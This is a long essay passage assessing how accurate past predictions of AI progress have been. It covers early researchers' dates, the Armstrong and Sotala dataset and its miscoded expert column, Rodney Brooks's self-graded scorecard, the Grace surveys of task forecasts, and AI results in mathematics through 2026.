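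The mathematician I. J. Good is unusual because he gave several dates, some with a margin of error. In 1959 he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take twenty years "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", or between 13 and 30 years. In 1962 he guessed that machines would be making explosive progress in science by 1978. By 1970 he expected a machine that could far surpass anyone at every intellectual activity around 1994, give or take ten years. His date moved sixteen years later between 1962 and 1970, a slide rate of about 2, although he described the event a little differently each time. Laplace's rule would move the date just as fast after a run of failures, but even the latest date in his ranges, 2004, was too early.

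These men published dates partly because they were hopeful. Muehlhauser found that most early AI publications don't say how long human-level AI will take, and some cautious predictions are now little known. In 1960 the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider expected people and computers to think together for a time before machines could do much on their own, and wrote that this period might last ten years or five hundred. In 1963 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, didn't expect imitating the brain's networks of neurons to produce much that was spectacular "within the next decade or two". He was right, since neural networks didn't begin to outclass other methods until around 2012. In the same article, Shannon also warned that predictions about science are usually too conservative, because people assume a steady rate of progress when it tends to speed up.

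Overconfident predictions of human-level AI came mainly from the years 1956 to 1973. Muehlhauser found little support in the 1980s for the common claim that AI researchers promise human-level machines in every boom. Most of the excitement in that decade was about expert systems, programs that did narrow jobs such as configuring computer orders. The collection that Armstrong and Sotala used contains only three individual predictions of human-level AI published between 1971 and 1992, all based on trends in computing power.

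### Radiologists and self-driving cars

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it obvious that AI would do better than radiologists within five years, but said it might take ten. Both periods have passed, and hospitals still employ and train radiologists. In 2025 Hinton told the *New York Times* that he had spoken too broadly, that he had meant only image analysis, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

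The narrower claim is closer to the truth, because AI has become good at finding some diseases in scans. But Hinton was wrong partly because he treated reading scans as the whole occupation. Radiologists also decide which scans a patient needs, carry out procedures and advise other doctors.

Car and technology executives made many similar promises about self-driving cars. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, a founder of the company that makes Roomba vacuum cleaners, keeps a chart of twenty such predictions from around 2017. According to his *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026), eighteen had fallen due by the end of 2025, and none of them had come true. Brooks uses the chart to illustrate hype, so it doesn't show how often executives were wrong in general, but this is still a very poor record for people who knew their own companies' plans.

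By mid-2026, part of what they had promised existed. Waymo, a sister company of Google, had driverless taxis in five major US cities in 2025 and planned to reach ten in 2026, according to *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (Brooks, 2026). But in May 2026 it pulled back from freeway driving after several safety incidents.

Waymo's cars also depend on people. Brooks describes remote staff who can tell a car to ignore a dead traffic light, and gig workers who shut doors that passengers leave open. A passenger in San Francisco would probably say that self-driving cars arrived a few years late, but someone who expected to buy a car that could drive itself anywhere would say they haven't arrived yet.

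### What researchers said when someone asked them

*Machines and the Theory of Intelligence* (1973), by the Edinburgh AI researcher Donald Michie, reported a 1972 poll of 67 British and American computer scientists who worked in AI or close to it. They estimated how long it would take to build a computer system with the intelligence of an adult human. By Muehlhauser's reading of the results, 27% answered twenty years or less, 32% between twenty and fifty years, and 42% more than fifty years.

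Two years after the *Life* article, almost three-quarters of these researchers expected to wait more than twenty years. Grace (2015) pointed out in *Michie and overoptimism* that these answers had not yet been proved wrong. But the fifty-year mark passed in 2022 without human-level AI, so 59% of all the answers were too early. The other 42% were right, but "more than fifty years" has no upper limit, so they would have been right whether AI arrived in 2023 or in 2500.

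The poll included people who might never have published a date, so it should be less biased towards optimists than a list of famous quotations. But AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* notes that Michie barely describes the method, and that it isn't clear whether he ran the poll himself. Nobody seems to have asked the respondents how confident they were.

The date of the poll also matters, because by 1972 researchers had seen fifteen years of disappointing progress and many had become more cautious. No one polled them in 1960, so we can't tell how much of the increase in predicted waits came from asking a wider group and how much came from experience. Muehlhauser knew of no other expert survey on human-level AI until 2005. Michie would have preferred something better than opinions, but wrote that an "objective basis is lacking at present" for predicting how fast machine intelligence would develop.

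### Ninety-five dates

To look beyond the famous cases, Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter, working for the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI), searched the literature and found 257 predictions about AI made since 1950. Of these, 95 gave a date for something like human-level AI. Armstrong and Sotala's 2012 paper used this collection.

Armstrong reduced each of the 95 predictions to a single year, usually the year given a 50% chance or the midpoint of a range. For a group of experts he used the median answer, so the collection apparently counts Michie's whole poll as one prediction. Some predictions were only for a partial AI or only for a superintelligent one. He used their dates unchanged because there were few of either kind, and about as many of one as of the other.

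The predicted dates differed widely, often by fifty years, and seven fell after 2100. But many people predicted a similar waiting time. Of the 62 predictions the paper attributes to experts, 21 (34%) put AI between 16 and 25 years ahead. So did 13 (39%) of the 33 it attributes to non-experts. If people had spread their answers evenly over the following 75 years, only about 13% would have fallen in that ten-year band. This clustering is the main evidence for a weaker form of Platt's law.

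The 15 predictions that had already failed showed a pattern of waiting times similar to that of the full set of 95. Armstrong and Sotala took this as a warning that newer predictions might suffer from the same errors, but some resemblance was inevitable because the 95 included the failed predictions. The same waiting time can also be wrong in one year and right in another. A prediction of "twenty years" made in 1965 was badly wrong, but one made in 2010 pointed to 2030 and may turn out to be nearly right.

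Armstrong and Sotala also tested the Maes-Garreau law, which holds that people predict AI will arrive near the end of their own lives, just in time to save them. Kevin Kelly, an editor at *Wired*, proposed the law in 2007. Of the 55 predictions for which they could estimate the predictor's life expectancy, only 12 (22%) gave a date within five years of the predictor's expected death, so the law failed.

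A larger collection can still be unrepresentative. Muehlhauser examined an edited version with 65 individual forecasts and found that 46 came from three groups. Five were by the earliest AI scientists, and 18 were by a close-knit circle of futurists who had met on mailing lists in the 1990s. The other 23 came from interviews that Alexander Kruel conducted in 2011 and 2012. Most of those interviews appeared on LessWrong, a website created by MIRI, whose contractors had assembled the collection. If the contractors had mixed with machine-learning researchers instead, they might have found quite different dates.

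### The mistake about experts

The most quoted finding of Armstrong and Sotala (2012) was that experts' predictions looked just like everyone else's. Grace's *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (2016) showed that this finding rested on a misread spreadsheet, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed. The published data don't record who was an expert. They include a column for how each person arrived at a prediction, with entries such as "causal model", "outside view", "expert authority" and "unclear". The entry is "expert authority" for 62 predictions, which matches the paper's number of experts, and the remaining 33 match its number of non-experts.

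"Expert authority" seems to cover predictions where an expert gave a date without further reasons and predictions where a non-expert relied on experts' opinions. An AI researcher who explained a prediction with a model would therefore have counted as a non-expert. Good, Brooks, the inventor Ray Kurzweil and two others appear in both groups because they made more than one prediction. The AI researcher Marcus Hutter is among the non-experts, and Darrach, the journalist whom Minsky accused of making up a quotation, is among the experts.

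Grace thought that only about ten of the 95 entries were obviously in the wrong group, though thirty more were doubtful for other reasons. The labels are therefore related to expertise, but too weakly to support a conclusion about it. The mistake also removes an objection to Scott Alexander's point about retirement, because the data never properly compared researchers with outsiders such as novelists.

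Grace didn't have time to sort all the predictors by expertise and repeat the analysis. Armstrong instead recounted the waiting times for four groups of people:

| Group | AI in 10 to 25 years | AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on AGI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |
| All groups | 36% | 22% |

AGI researchers were twice as likely as other AI researchers to expect a wait of 10 to 25 years, and half of the people outside the three specialist groups expected to wait more than 75. Armstrong called the data "incredibly sparse", but still thought every group except the non-specialists favoured 10 to 25 years. That preference is weak among the other AI researchers, since almost as many of them gave more than 75 years.

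The recount doesn't show that AGI researchers knew more. People who think AGI is close have more reason to work on it, and AI Impacts guessed that this selection could make a group's median date around two decades earlier. But if AGI arrives in the early 2030s, many of the AGI researchers in the collection will have been much closer than the people who predicted the 2080s.

In their 2026 review for RAND, Sarma and colleagues still quote the original claim that expert forecasts were "indistinguishable from non-expert predictions and past failed predictions", without mentioning the correction. Grace had published it ten years earlier, and AI Impacts had warned of errors in the analysis a year before that. But both appeared on a website, and readers who check the original paper will still find the claim there.

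The miscoded column accidentally allows a comparison more relevant to gut-feeling timelines, roughly between people who rely on unexplained judgement and people who use other methods. The "expert authority" group put AI 16 to 25 years away in 34% of cases and the rest did so in 39%, so giving reasons apparently made little difference to the dates.

The data are too mixed to settle this. The second group contains models and philosophical arguments, but also guesses by non-experts, repeated predictions and entries that nobody could classify, so both groups include gut feelings. Whether a person mentions reasons can also depend on the occasion. Grace's example is Kurzweil, whose date hardly changes whether or not he mentions trends in computer hardware. With groups of 62 and 33, a real difference of fifteen percentage points could also easily go unnoticed.

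A proper comparison would separate predictions that included a calculation from those that didn't, and count each person once. It would show only whether the two methods produce similar waiting times, not which is more accurate.

### A sceptic's scorecard

Brooks has kept a much better record of his own predictions. On 1 January 2018 he published a list of dated forecasts about self-driving cars, robotics and AI, and human spaceflight. He promised to mark them every New Year's Day until 2050, just after his 95th birthday. He predicts that most of the events will happen "no earlier than" a certain year, and for some he adds a year by which they will have happened. He labels others "not in my lifetime", which he defines as not before 2050. He never changes the original wording, so readers can check his marking.

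By January 2023 Rodney Brooks had judged 14 of his predictions accurate, according to Slashdot's *Rodney Brooks Reviews 5-Year-Old Predictions*. In a scorecard with the same total, he listed only one event he had been too pessimistic about. Three years later he thought his forecasts had held up "pretty well" but had been a little too optimistic overall, although many readers in 2018 had considered them gloomy. For example, enthusiasts had called him a pessimist for saying that electric cars wouldn't reach 30% of US car sales before 2027, but in 2025 the share was under 8.5%.

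Brooks's best AI prediction was partly luck, as he admits. In 2018, he predicted that the field's next big thing after deep learning would emerge between 2023 and 2027 and grow out of already published research. Large language models became that big thing in 2023, and the key paper behind them dates from 2017, but Brooks had no idea that it would be language models. He also expected a conversational agent with good long-term memory to be in use by 2025, but judged that current systems fell short and marked his prediction too optimistic.

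A sceptic can easily get a "no earlier than" prediction right, because it fails only if the event comes early. Brooks predicted that a major city would ban human drivers from a sizeable area no earlier than 2027, but by 2031. In July 2026 he said the first date was safe because no city, except perhaps Singapore, had even considered the idea. For the same reason, he thought the second date was at serious risk of being missed. If he had given only the first date, his prediction would have counted as fully correct even if no city ever introduced a ban. He has considered marking such cases in a separate colour.

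He also judges his own predictions. In 2018 he predicted that no major US city would have a driverless taxi service with free choice of pick-up and drop-off points before 2032. By January 2025 he had admitted that Waymo's service in San Francisco looked and felt like one, but he didn't count it because people sometimes help the cars remotely. He calls this category "hemming and hawing".

Yet in July 2026, when Brooks graded his prediction that fifty large cities wouldn't have driverless taxis before 2028, he agreed to count services like Waymo's. Counting them didn't threaten the prediction, because Waymo expected to be in only about ten cities by the end of the year. By the same looser standard, he would have had to grade his first prediction as years too pessimistic. An independent judge would probably have used the same standard for both.

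Brooks gives no probabilities, so nobody can measure his calibration. His list is mostly about machines that move around in the physical world, where progress has been slow, and contains almost nothing about mathematics or programming, where AI has improved fastest. His record is therefore good evidence that people expected too much of cars and robots, but weak evidence about how long AI will take to match people at intellectual work.

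After the July review, 19 predictions remained open, none due before 2030. One is that no robot will seem as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog before 2048. Another is that no robot in Brooks's lifetime will understand people as well as a six-year-old does. A laboratory success could prove either one wrong in any year, but Brooks can't mark them right until the late 2040s.

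## How did researchers' predictions for specific tasks turn out?

Rodney Brooks scores his own predictions, but the AI researchers in Katja Grace's surveys left that to others. Since 2016, her team has asked them when AI will be able to do 32 narrow tasks, such as folding laundry and playing poker. The 2016 answers gave dates of 2026 or earlier for 28 of the 30 non-mathematical tasks, so we can now check for dates that were too early as well as too late.

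The researchers gave similar answers in 2016 and 2022, but they looked very accurate the first time and very inaccurate the second. Their predicted dates were mostly too late for writing and programming, and too early for laundry and several video games.

### Deciding when AI has done a task

Scott Alexander graded both sets of answers for Asterisk in June 2023. For each task, he compared the median year by which researchers gave AI a 50% chance of success with the year AI first succeeded. Three judges ruled on the achievements. Alexander admitted that choosing the year of first success was hard and subjective.

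His two tables give different results for two tasks. In the table for the 2016 answers, AI could turn a short video into a 3D scene by 2021 and transcribe speech as well as a person by 2022. The table for the 2022 answers lists both tasks as not yet done. If he had used the second table's results for both sets of answers, the 2016 dates would have been too late for four tasks instead of six. If he had used the first table's results for both, eleven tasks instead of nine would have come earlier than the 2022 answers predicted.

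Some of Alexander's short labels also differ from the questions. One label is "Fold laundry as well as the best humans", but Grace and colleagues asked about folding it as well and as fast as the median employee of a clothing shop, which is easier. Another question required AI to find simple facts on the internet and answer better than an expert. Alexander counted ChatGPT as meeting this, although it couldn't search the internet when it came out in November 2022. Chatbots that could search came some months later, but the delay makes little difference because the predicted date was the middle of 2026.

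Levermore (2023), a researcher at Rethink Priorities, had marked the 2016 answers separately a few months earlier. He and Alexander agreed on every task but one of the 32, writing a history essay that would get high grades at school. Alexander dated it to 2023, while Levermore counted it as not yet done. In an online discussion of the marks, *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 expert survey*, the case against ChatGPT was that nobody seemed to have published a high-scoring example, and that one teacher had given two of its history essays 9 out of 20 or lower. Few people today would dispute that AI can do this task, but the disagreement shows that two careful graders can differ by a year or so on when a task was first done.

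### The 2016 answers

By Alexander's count, the 2016 dates were too early for six tasks and too late for six. If the years in his table are taken literally, eight were too early, because AI managed three of the tasks between six months and a year after the predicted date. On either count, the researchers had no strong bias toward early or late dates. They got the year exactly right for poker (2019) and the history essay (2023). Only one task, beating the best players of the video game Angry Birds, remained undone after the date by which they had been 90% sure AI would do it.

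Levermore estimated that the researchers' probabilities implied about nine successes by early 2023, and he counted ten. He also calculated their Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability given to an event and its outcome (1 if it happened, 0 if it didn't). A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always says 50% scores 0.25. The researchers scored 0.21. Multiplying every predicted wait by 1.5 would have worsened their score to 0.27, and dividing every wait by 1.5 would have worsened it to 0.29.

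He then shuffled the dates at random among the tasks, which gave a worse score of 0.31. He took this as slight evidence that researchers knew which parts of AI would advance fastest. But someone who gave all 32 tasks the same 31% chance, the share that succeeded, would also have scored about 0.21. The researchers were good at predicting how many tasks AI would manage, but their separate dates for each task added very little accuracy. Levermore's method was a bit harsh on them because he rounded their probabilities down when a date fell between two of their answers.

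Both graders also used only the forecasts of researchers who had named years. That group gave a 50% chance that AI would produce a song good enough for the US Top 40 within ten years, while those who gave probabilities put the chance at only 27.5%.

### The 2022 answers

Grace's team asked about the same tasks in the summer of 2022. This time, by Alexander's count, AI did nine of them earlier than predicted and none later. In eight of the nine cases, AI succeeded before the date by which researchers had given it a 10% chance.

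Alexander graded the 2022 answers in 2023, and the earliest date in them was 2024. No date could yet have proved too early, so the absence of late arrivals means less than it seems to.

The errors on early arrivals are harder to excuse, because AI had already done three of the nine tasks before the survey went out. The program Pluribus beat leading poker players in 2019, and all three judges agreed that it was good enough to win the World Series of Poker, but the researchers expected AI to reach that level in 2027. They expected AI to group unfamiliar images and write simple Python code in 2025, although it had done both in 2021. Grace's team had kept every old task on the list, whether or not AI had done it, so that the surveys would match. A researcher who saw poker on a list of future achievements might reasonably have assumed that the question meant something harder than what Pluribus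 had done.

Alexander tested this excuse with the five tasks that ChatGPT completed about three months after the survey. Their presence on the list could not have confused anyone, yet the researchers had predicted they were four to ten years away, much like the others. This is good evidence but not a perfect control, because the judges had seen ChatGPT when they ruled, while the respondents had to imagine what would count. One of the five tasks was to explain a machine's moves in any computer game in a way that a layman would find concise and complete, and another was to learn to sort long lists efficiently without being given the form of the solution. A strict judge might reject ChatGPT on both, but seven tasks would still have come early.

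The researchers were also poor at predicting which tasks AI would do sooner. Alexander found a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 (0 is no relationship, 1 is a perfect one) between the tasks they expected soonest and the ones AI actually did. In 2022, they expected Angry Birds to come first.

### The list at the end of 2026

Three more years of results have settled some of the open tasks, including one that both graders had marked as undone.

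| Task | Date given in 2016 | Date given in 2022 | When AI did it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write simple Python code, such as a sorting program | 2026 | 2025 | 2021 |
| Transcribe varied accents in a noisy place | 2026 | 2027 | 2022, by one of Alexander's tables |
| Give good answers to unsettled factual questions | 2026 | 2032 | 2022 |
| Write a history essay that earns high grades | 2023 | 2025 | 2023 |
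| Outrun the fastest people over 5 km | 2026 | 2032 | 2026 |
| Beat the best Angry Birds players | 2020 | 2024 | Not by early 2026 |
| Play a new computer game as well as a novice within ten minutes | 2026 | 2032 | Not by early 2026 |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop employee | mid-2021 | 2027 | Apparently not by November 2026 |

Programming is where AI has gone furthest beyond the survey's task, which was to write code for something like quicksort, a standard list-sorting method that computing students learn early on. An AI agent from the Japanese company Sakana AI has since finished first in a contest on AtCoder, a competitive programming site, ahead of 804 human participants and at a computing cost of $1,300. At the site's 2026 world finals, an OpenAI system solved all five problems in the algorithm division and beat every human finalist, as reported in The Decoder's *OpenAI's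 AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest*.

Speech transcription is a less dramatic case. AI only had to be as accurate as a typical person, and OpenAI's transcription system Whisper, released in September 2022, was already close to professional transcribers in English. Whether it could match a typical person in a noisy room with many accents was debatable, which may be why Alexander marked the task in two ways. Even if AI didn't reach that standard until 2024, it did so earlier than both predictions.

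The race was more of a surprise. In April 2025, only six robot teams finished China's first half-marathon for people and robots, all in more than two and a half hours, and operators had to guide most of the machines, according to *Showcasing Chinese technological speed* (2026), an article in *China Today* magazine. A year later, a humanoid robot made by the phone company Honor finished in 50 minutes and 26 seconds while navigating for itself. The human record is about 57 minutes, according to ABC News' *Humanoid robot sprints to victory in Beijing, beating human half-marathon record* (2026). The robot averaged about twelve minutes per 5 km, while the fastest men take about twelve and a half to run that distance.

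Robots have become faster than people over short distances too. In August 2026 one ran 400 metres in 38.15 seconds, almost five seconds faster than the human record, according to People's Daily Online's *Robot "Tiangong" breaks men's 400m world record* (2026). Global Times' *Half-marathon champion robot 'Lightning' to take on record-holder 'Tiangong'* (2026) gives a time of 8.86 seconds for 100 metres, compared with Usain Bolt's 9.58. The survey asked when it would be feasible for a robot to beat the best human runners in a 5 km street race. Robots have now beaten the human records at 400 metres and 21 kilometres, so there is little doubt that it is feasible, though a strict judge could still wait for an actual race.

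Angry Birds, by contrast, has taken AI longer than researchers predicted. People were still undefeated at the game's annual AI competition in 2017, according to TU Dresden's *Sebastian Rudolph wins Angry Birds competition at AI conference*. *DeepPHY* (2025) gave AI models pictures of the screen and asked them to plan each shot. The best model succeeded 41% of the time, compared with 65% for non-expert human players. People did better by spotting a single block whose removal would bring down a tower. Some models earned as many stars as people on the levels they completed, so the models probably failed because they misjudged what would fall, not only because they aimed badly.

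In *AI GameStore* (2026), which tested models on newly written versions of popular games, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 also often couldn't find the right angle for a shot in a game adapted from Angry Birds. Stronger models have come out since and may do better, but both predicted dates had already passed.

Those results come from general-purpose models, which may make Angry Birds look further off than it is. The survey asked only what was feasible, and a laboratory that spent a year working only on Angry Birds might well succeed. The same doubt applies to StarCraft 2, a fast strategy game. DeepMind's AlphaStar outranked 99.8% of human players in 2019 but couldn't reliably beat the champions, and DeepMind moved on to other work. Both graders marked the task as undone in 2023, which may be because it was too hard or because nobody with enough money was still interested.

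People also still learn unfamiliar games far faster than any AI model, according to research by Julian Togelius described in NYU's *Humans Can Still Beat AI at Video Games*. The failures in *AI GameStore* fit this finding. Human players made the same early mistakes as GPT-5.2, but quickly worked out how each game worked and changed their strategy. Unless a newer model has closed that gap, the 2016 date for this task was too early.

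Among physical tasks, the researchers were most clearly wrong about folding laundry. In 2016 they thought AI would probably be able to do it by the middle of 2021, and they were 90% sure it would by 2026. Alexander and Levermore both judged in 2023 that AI hadn't done it yet. In November 2026, Ege Erdil forecast that robots would fold laundry at about human speed by the end of 2027, which suggests they hadn't yet reached that speed.

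### Why the same answers worked once

Grace's team surveyed researchers in 2016 and 2022, and both times the median prediction for the 5 km race was ten years. The robot ran in 2026, so the first prediction was exactly right and the second was six years too late. A habit of answering "ten years" can look like skill at predicting robotics, as it would have here if the team had run only the first survey.

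For the nine tasks that both of Alexander's tables mark as done, the dates predicted in 2016 were on average 1.6 years too late, and those predicted in 2022 were 5.7 years too late, even though the second group had six more years of evidence. These averages leave out every task that AI hadn't yet done, so they exaggerate how pessimistic both groups were. The comparison between the groups is fairer because it uses the same nine tasks.

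Alexander's explanation is that researchers based each estimate on how hard the task sounded. AI did eight of those nine tasks between 2021 and 2023. An estimate of five or ten years made in 2016 gave a date of 2021 or 2026, which was close, but the same estimate made in 2022 gave 2027 or 2032. Many in the 2022 group had shortened their estimates from ten years to five, but by then AI had already done the task or was a few months from doing it.

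For laundry, researchers predicted a wait of five and a half years in 2016 and still predicted five years in 2022. If Erdil is right, the first prediction was about six years too early and the second will be correct.

The 2022 answers can't be fully judged yet, because only six of their 32 dates fall before 2027. Sixteen fall in that year. AI did several of those sixteen tasks long ago, but the predictions for laundry and for building any Lego set with ordinary robot hands can't be shown to be too optimistic before 2027.

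### Which tasks came early, and which came late

Levermore concluded in 2023 that AI had progressed faster than researchers expected in writing and coding, and slower in games and robotics. By then, AI had missed the dates researchers predicted in 2016 for five tasks. Four of these were StarCraft, Angry Birds, Atari games and laundry, which fits the slower progress in games and robotics. The fifth was telephone banking, where AI had to handle unusual requests without annoying customers more than human staff do.

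But "games and robotics" is too broad a label for the late tasks, since poker and running arrived on time. Some of the late games share a limit on practice. The Atari task allowed only twenty minutes of play, and the new-game task less than ten, while Pluribus, the poker program, could play as many practice hands as its makers could pay for. Angry Birds has no such limit, but the question required new levels, so a program couldn't memorise the shots.

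Running and folding clothes differ in a similar way. A runner repeats nearly the same movement thousands of times, and engineers can improve the motors, balance and cooling separately, whereas every crumpled shirt is a new shape. Robots went quickly from stumbling to beating the half-marathon record, which shows that progress on physical tasks can be fast, but it is weak evidence that robots will soon be good with their hands.

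These misses weaken the claim that experts generally expect progress to come later than it does. The claim is wrong for the 2016 answers, where at least as many dates were too early as too late. It holds much better for language and code, where the researchers' dates for several tasks were too late in both surveys, and badly so in 2022. Correcting a researcher's date for bias therefore requires knowing what kind of task it is for.

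The distinction matters even more for HLMI, which covers every task and so can't arrive until machines can do the last one. Early success with essays doesn't bring HLMI forward if laundry comes late. Researchers could be too pessimistic about most tasks and still too optimistic about HLMI. Definitions of AGI that cover only intellectual work don't require laundry, but slow learning in unfamiliar games would still count against a machine if it reflects a more general weakness in learning new things.

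## How wrong were the dates predicted for mathematics?

In 2016, the median date that AI researchers gave for AI proving new theorems fit for a top mathematics journal was 2066, fifty years away. AI did it in 2026, making this the clearest case of a fifty-year estimate that turned out to be too long. Katja Grace's team recorded the prediction in advance, along with dates for 31 other tasks, so it isn't known only because it failed, as Wilbur Wright's is.

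The researchers expected mathematics to be one of the last things AI would learn. In Asterisk's table, they put only three of the 32 tasks more than twenty years away: proving the theorems, writing a best-selling novel (2046), and matching the top entrants in the Putnam competition, a very hard mathematics contest for North American undergraduates (2051). The theorem date was five years later than the survey's date for HLMI, although a machine that beats people at every task must also beat them at proving theorems. The two dates come from different ways of combining answers, which may explain some of the mismatch.

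By 2023 the predicted order made more sense. Grace and colleagues reported a predicted wait of 22 years for the theorems, two years shorter than for HLMI. The predicted wait for solving a long-standing open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was 27 years. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for each of the seven Millennium Prize problems.

### From Olympiad gold to the Riemann hypothesis

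djbinder (2026) recalls in *Quantifying the mathocalypse* that a few years ago people were mocking AI models because they couldn't multiply numbers reliably. In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. In a 2022 forecasting tournament on long-term risks, the median superforecaster had expected this in 2035 and the median expert in 2030. In December 2025, a program from the start-up Axiom solved all twelve Putnam problems, though it finished some of them after the contestants' time had run out.

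AI models then began to resolve research problems. On 20 May 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. According to Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, this was the first fairly famous problem that a language model had resolved. In July, Anthropic's model Fable helped find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, an old claim in algebra.

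In September OpenAI solved a Millennium Prize problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. The problem asks whether a flow that starts smoothly can speed up without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes a whirlpool that does this. It shrinks and stretches as it spins faster, while its energy stays finite. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) called this by far the most important proof an AI model had found, if it survived further scrutiny.

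The proof relies on an outside force acting on the fluid. The official problem allows such a force, but many experts had imagined the problem without one, so Scientific American described the problem as solved only as written. About ten weeks later, on 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a stronger solution that answered this objection. *Shaping the Future of Mathematics with AI* (Brune and van Erven, 2026) lists both the forced and the unforced problem among the year's results.

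The same day, Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers. He had worked on it with Anthropic's model Claude. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof the next day.

| Feat | Who predicted it, and when | Predicted date | Actual date | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theorems fit for top journals | AI researchers, 2016 | 2066 | 2026 | 40 years too late |
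| Theorems fit for top journals | AI researchers, 2022 | 2037 | 2026 | 11 years too late |
| Theorems fit for top journals | AI researchers, 2023 | 2045 | 2026 | 19 years too late |
| Matching top Putnam entrants | AI researchers, 2016 | 2051 | December 2025 | 26 years too late |
| Matching top Putnam entrants | AI researchers, 2022 | 2027 | December 2025 | 2 years too late |
| Olympiad gold | Superforecasters, 2022 | 2035 | July 2025 | 10 years too late |
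| Olympiad gold | Experts, 2022 | 2030 | July 2025 | 5 years too late |
| A problem of Millennium Prize rank | AI researchers, 2023 | 2050 | September 2026 | 24 years too late |
| A problem of Millennium Prize rank | AI researchers, December 2024 | about 2054 | September 2026 | 28 years too late |

The last prediction comes from a survey of over 1,000 researchers, according to Todd. It put the event about thirty years away, consistent with Platt's law, but it happened within two. If AI had the same chance of solving such a problem every year, and the median wait were thirty years, it would have had only a 4% chance of succeeding so soon.

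The predictions also did not improve steadily. Researchers surveyed in 2022 moved the theorem date 29 years earlier and came much closer, but those surveyed in 2023, who had more evidence, gave a later date. Part of that change may come from how the figures were calculated, because Alexander's figures for 2016 and 2022 are plain medians and the 2023 figure comes from averaged curves. The change from 2050 to 2054 may partly have the same cause. Still, neither date moved much closer in 2023 or 2024, while AI was improving quickly.

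The exact month is debatable for some of these feats. By August 2026 the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the top journals, hadn't accepted any paper written by AI, though the survey asked only for theorems that the journal could publish. The Riemann proof also relied heavily on human guidance. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites a report that contrasts the months Alpöge spent guiding Claude with OpenAI's release of hundreds of results in October, most of them from a single prompt. These disputes could move an actual date by a few months, which matters little when the predictions were off by 11 to 40 years.

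### Why the dates were so late

Mathematicians had good reason to think nobody could predict when these results would come. Terence Tao, one of the best-known living mathematicians, said in March 2026 that people prize problems like the Riemann hypothesis because solving them seems to require a new kind of mathematics, or a link between areas that nobody has connected. Armstrong and Sotala had used the same hypothesis as their example of a problem whose timing depends on insight. According to Williams, Tao later guessed that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050.

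If nobody can predict when an insight will come, though, forecasts should cover a wide range of dates, including early ones. Many people seem to have treated "we can't say when" as "a long time from now", but uncertainty about the date doesn't by itself imply a median of 2054.

OpenAI also seems to have found its proof more through hard labour than by waiting for an idea. Its staff gave every open Millennium problem to groups of AI agents, copies of a model that could run code and exchange messages. For Navier–Stokes, separate groups tried to prove and to disprove that smooth flows stay smooth. Nearly 100 agents first solved an easier question, about a fluid with no viscosity, in roughly 50 hours. The staff then moved agents over from the other problems, showed them this solution, and passed useful ideas between groups. The group that succeeded had about 10,000 agents running at once. It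 had the proof 88 hours after the first agents started, by which time the Navier–Stokes agents had written about 130 billion tokens, or word fragments.

Even so, OpenAI couldn't have predicted what this work would achieve. "We didn't expect it to solve any," its researcher Noam Brown said of the six open problems, as quoted in The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026). The company began on 1 September and had its proof on 5 September. This is good evidence for Yudkowsky's claim that people can be days from a success without knowing it. But it counts against another part of his argument, because the leading group, which had the best model and the most information, was also surprised.

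Todd, who gave AI a 7% chance of solving a Millennium problem by the end of 2027, lists two mistakes. He didn't expect AI to master the FrontierMath benchmark so quickly, and he thought there might be a bigger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new ideas. That worry was sensible, because a model can learn a great deal about known kinds of problem from training. But AI's disproof of the unit distance conjecture came only ten months after its Olympiad gold.

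The mathematician Daniel Litt had a similar view, and in March 2025 he bet that by 2030 AI would not be able to write, on its own, number theory papers as good as those in *Annals*. His opponent was Tamay Besiroglu, the AI researcher who defended a long wait for AGI in the podcast episode with Ege Erdil. Litt staked $750 against Besiroglu's $250, which made sense for him only if he thought AI had less than a 25% chance of succeeding. He conceded in August 2026, before AI had met the terms, because he expected it to meet them very soon.

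Litt's explanation, in Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI's math skills*, goes further than Todd's. In 2025 the models already had far more mathematical knowledge than any person, but they weren't producing the good research that a person with that knowledge would, so Litt concluded that they lacked certain abilities. Some of these turned out to be easier for AI to acquire than he expected, and others unnecessary. He thinks the models still lack many of the skills human mathematicians use, but make up for it with strengths people don't have.

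A list of what AI can't do is therefore a poor basis for predicting a date, even when every item is correct. The forecaster also has to know that the task requires those abilities. For mathematics, forecasters assumed that machines would need them because people do.

Forecasters also had few intermediate results to learn from. The people surveyed in December 2024 had seen neither Olympiad gold nor an AI solution to a famous open problem. Anyone who waited for the unit distance disproof before revising their forecast had less than four months until the Navier–Stokes result. History was little help, since by 2025 mathematicians had solved one Millennium problem in 25 years. That rate implies about an 18% chance that anyone would solve another within five years, which is close to a panel of experts' estimate.

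### A question about mathematics or about a prize

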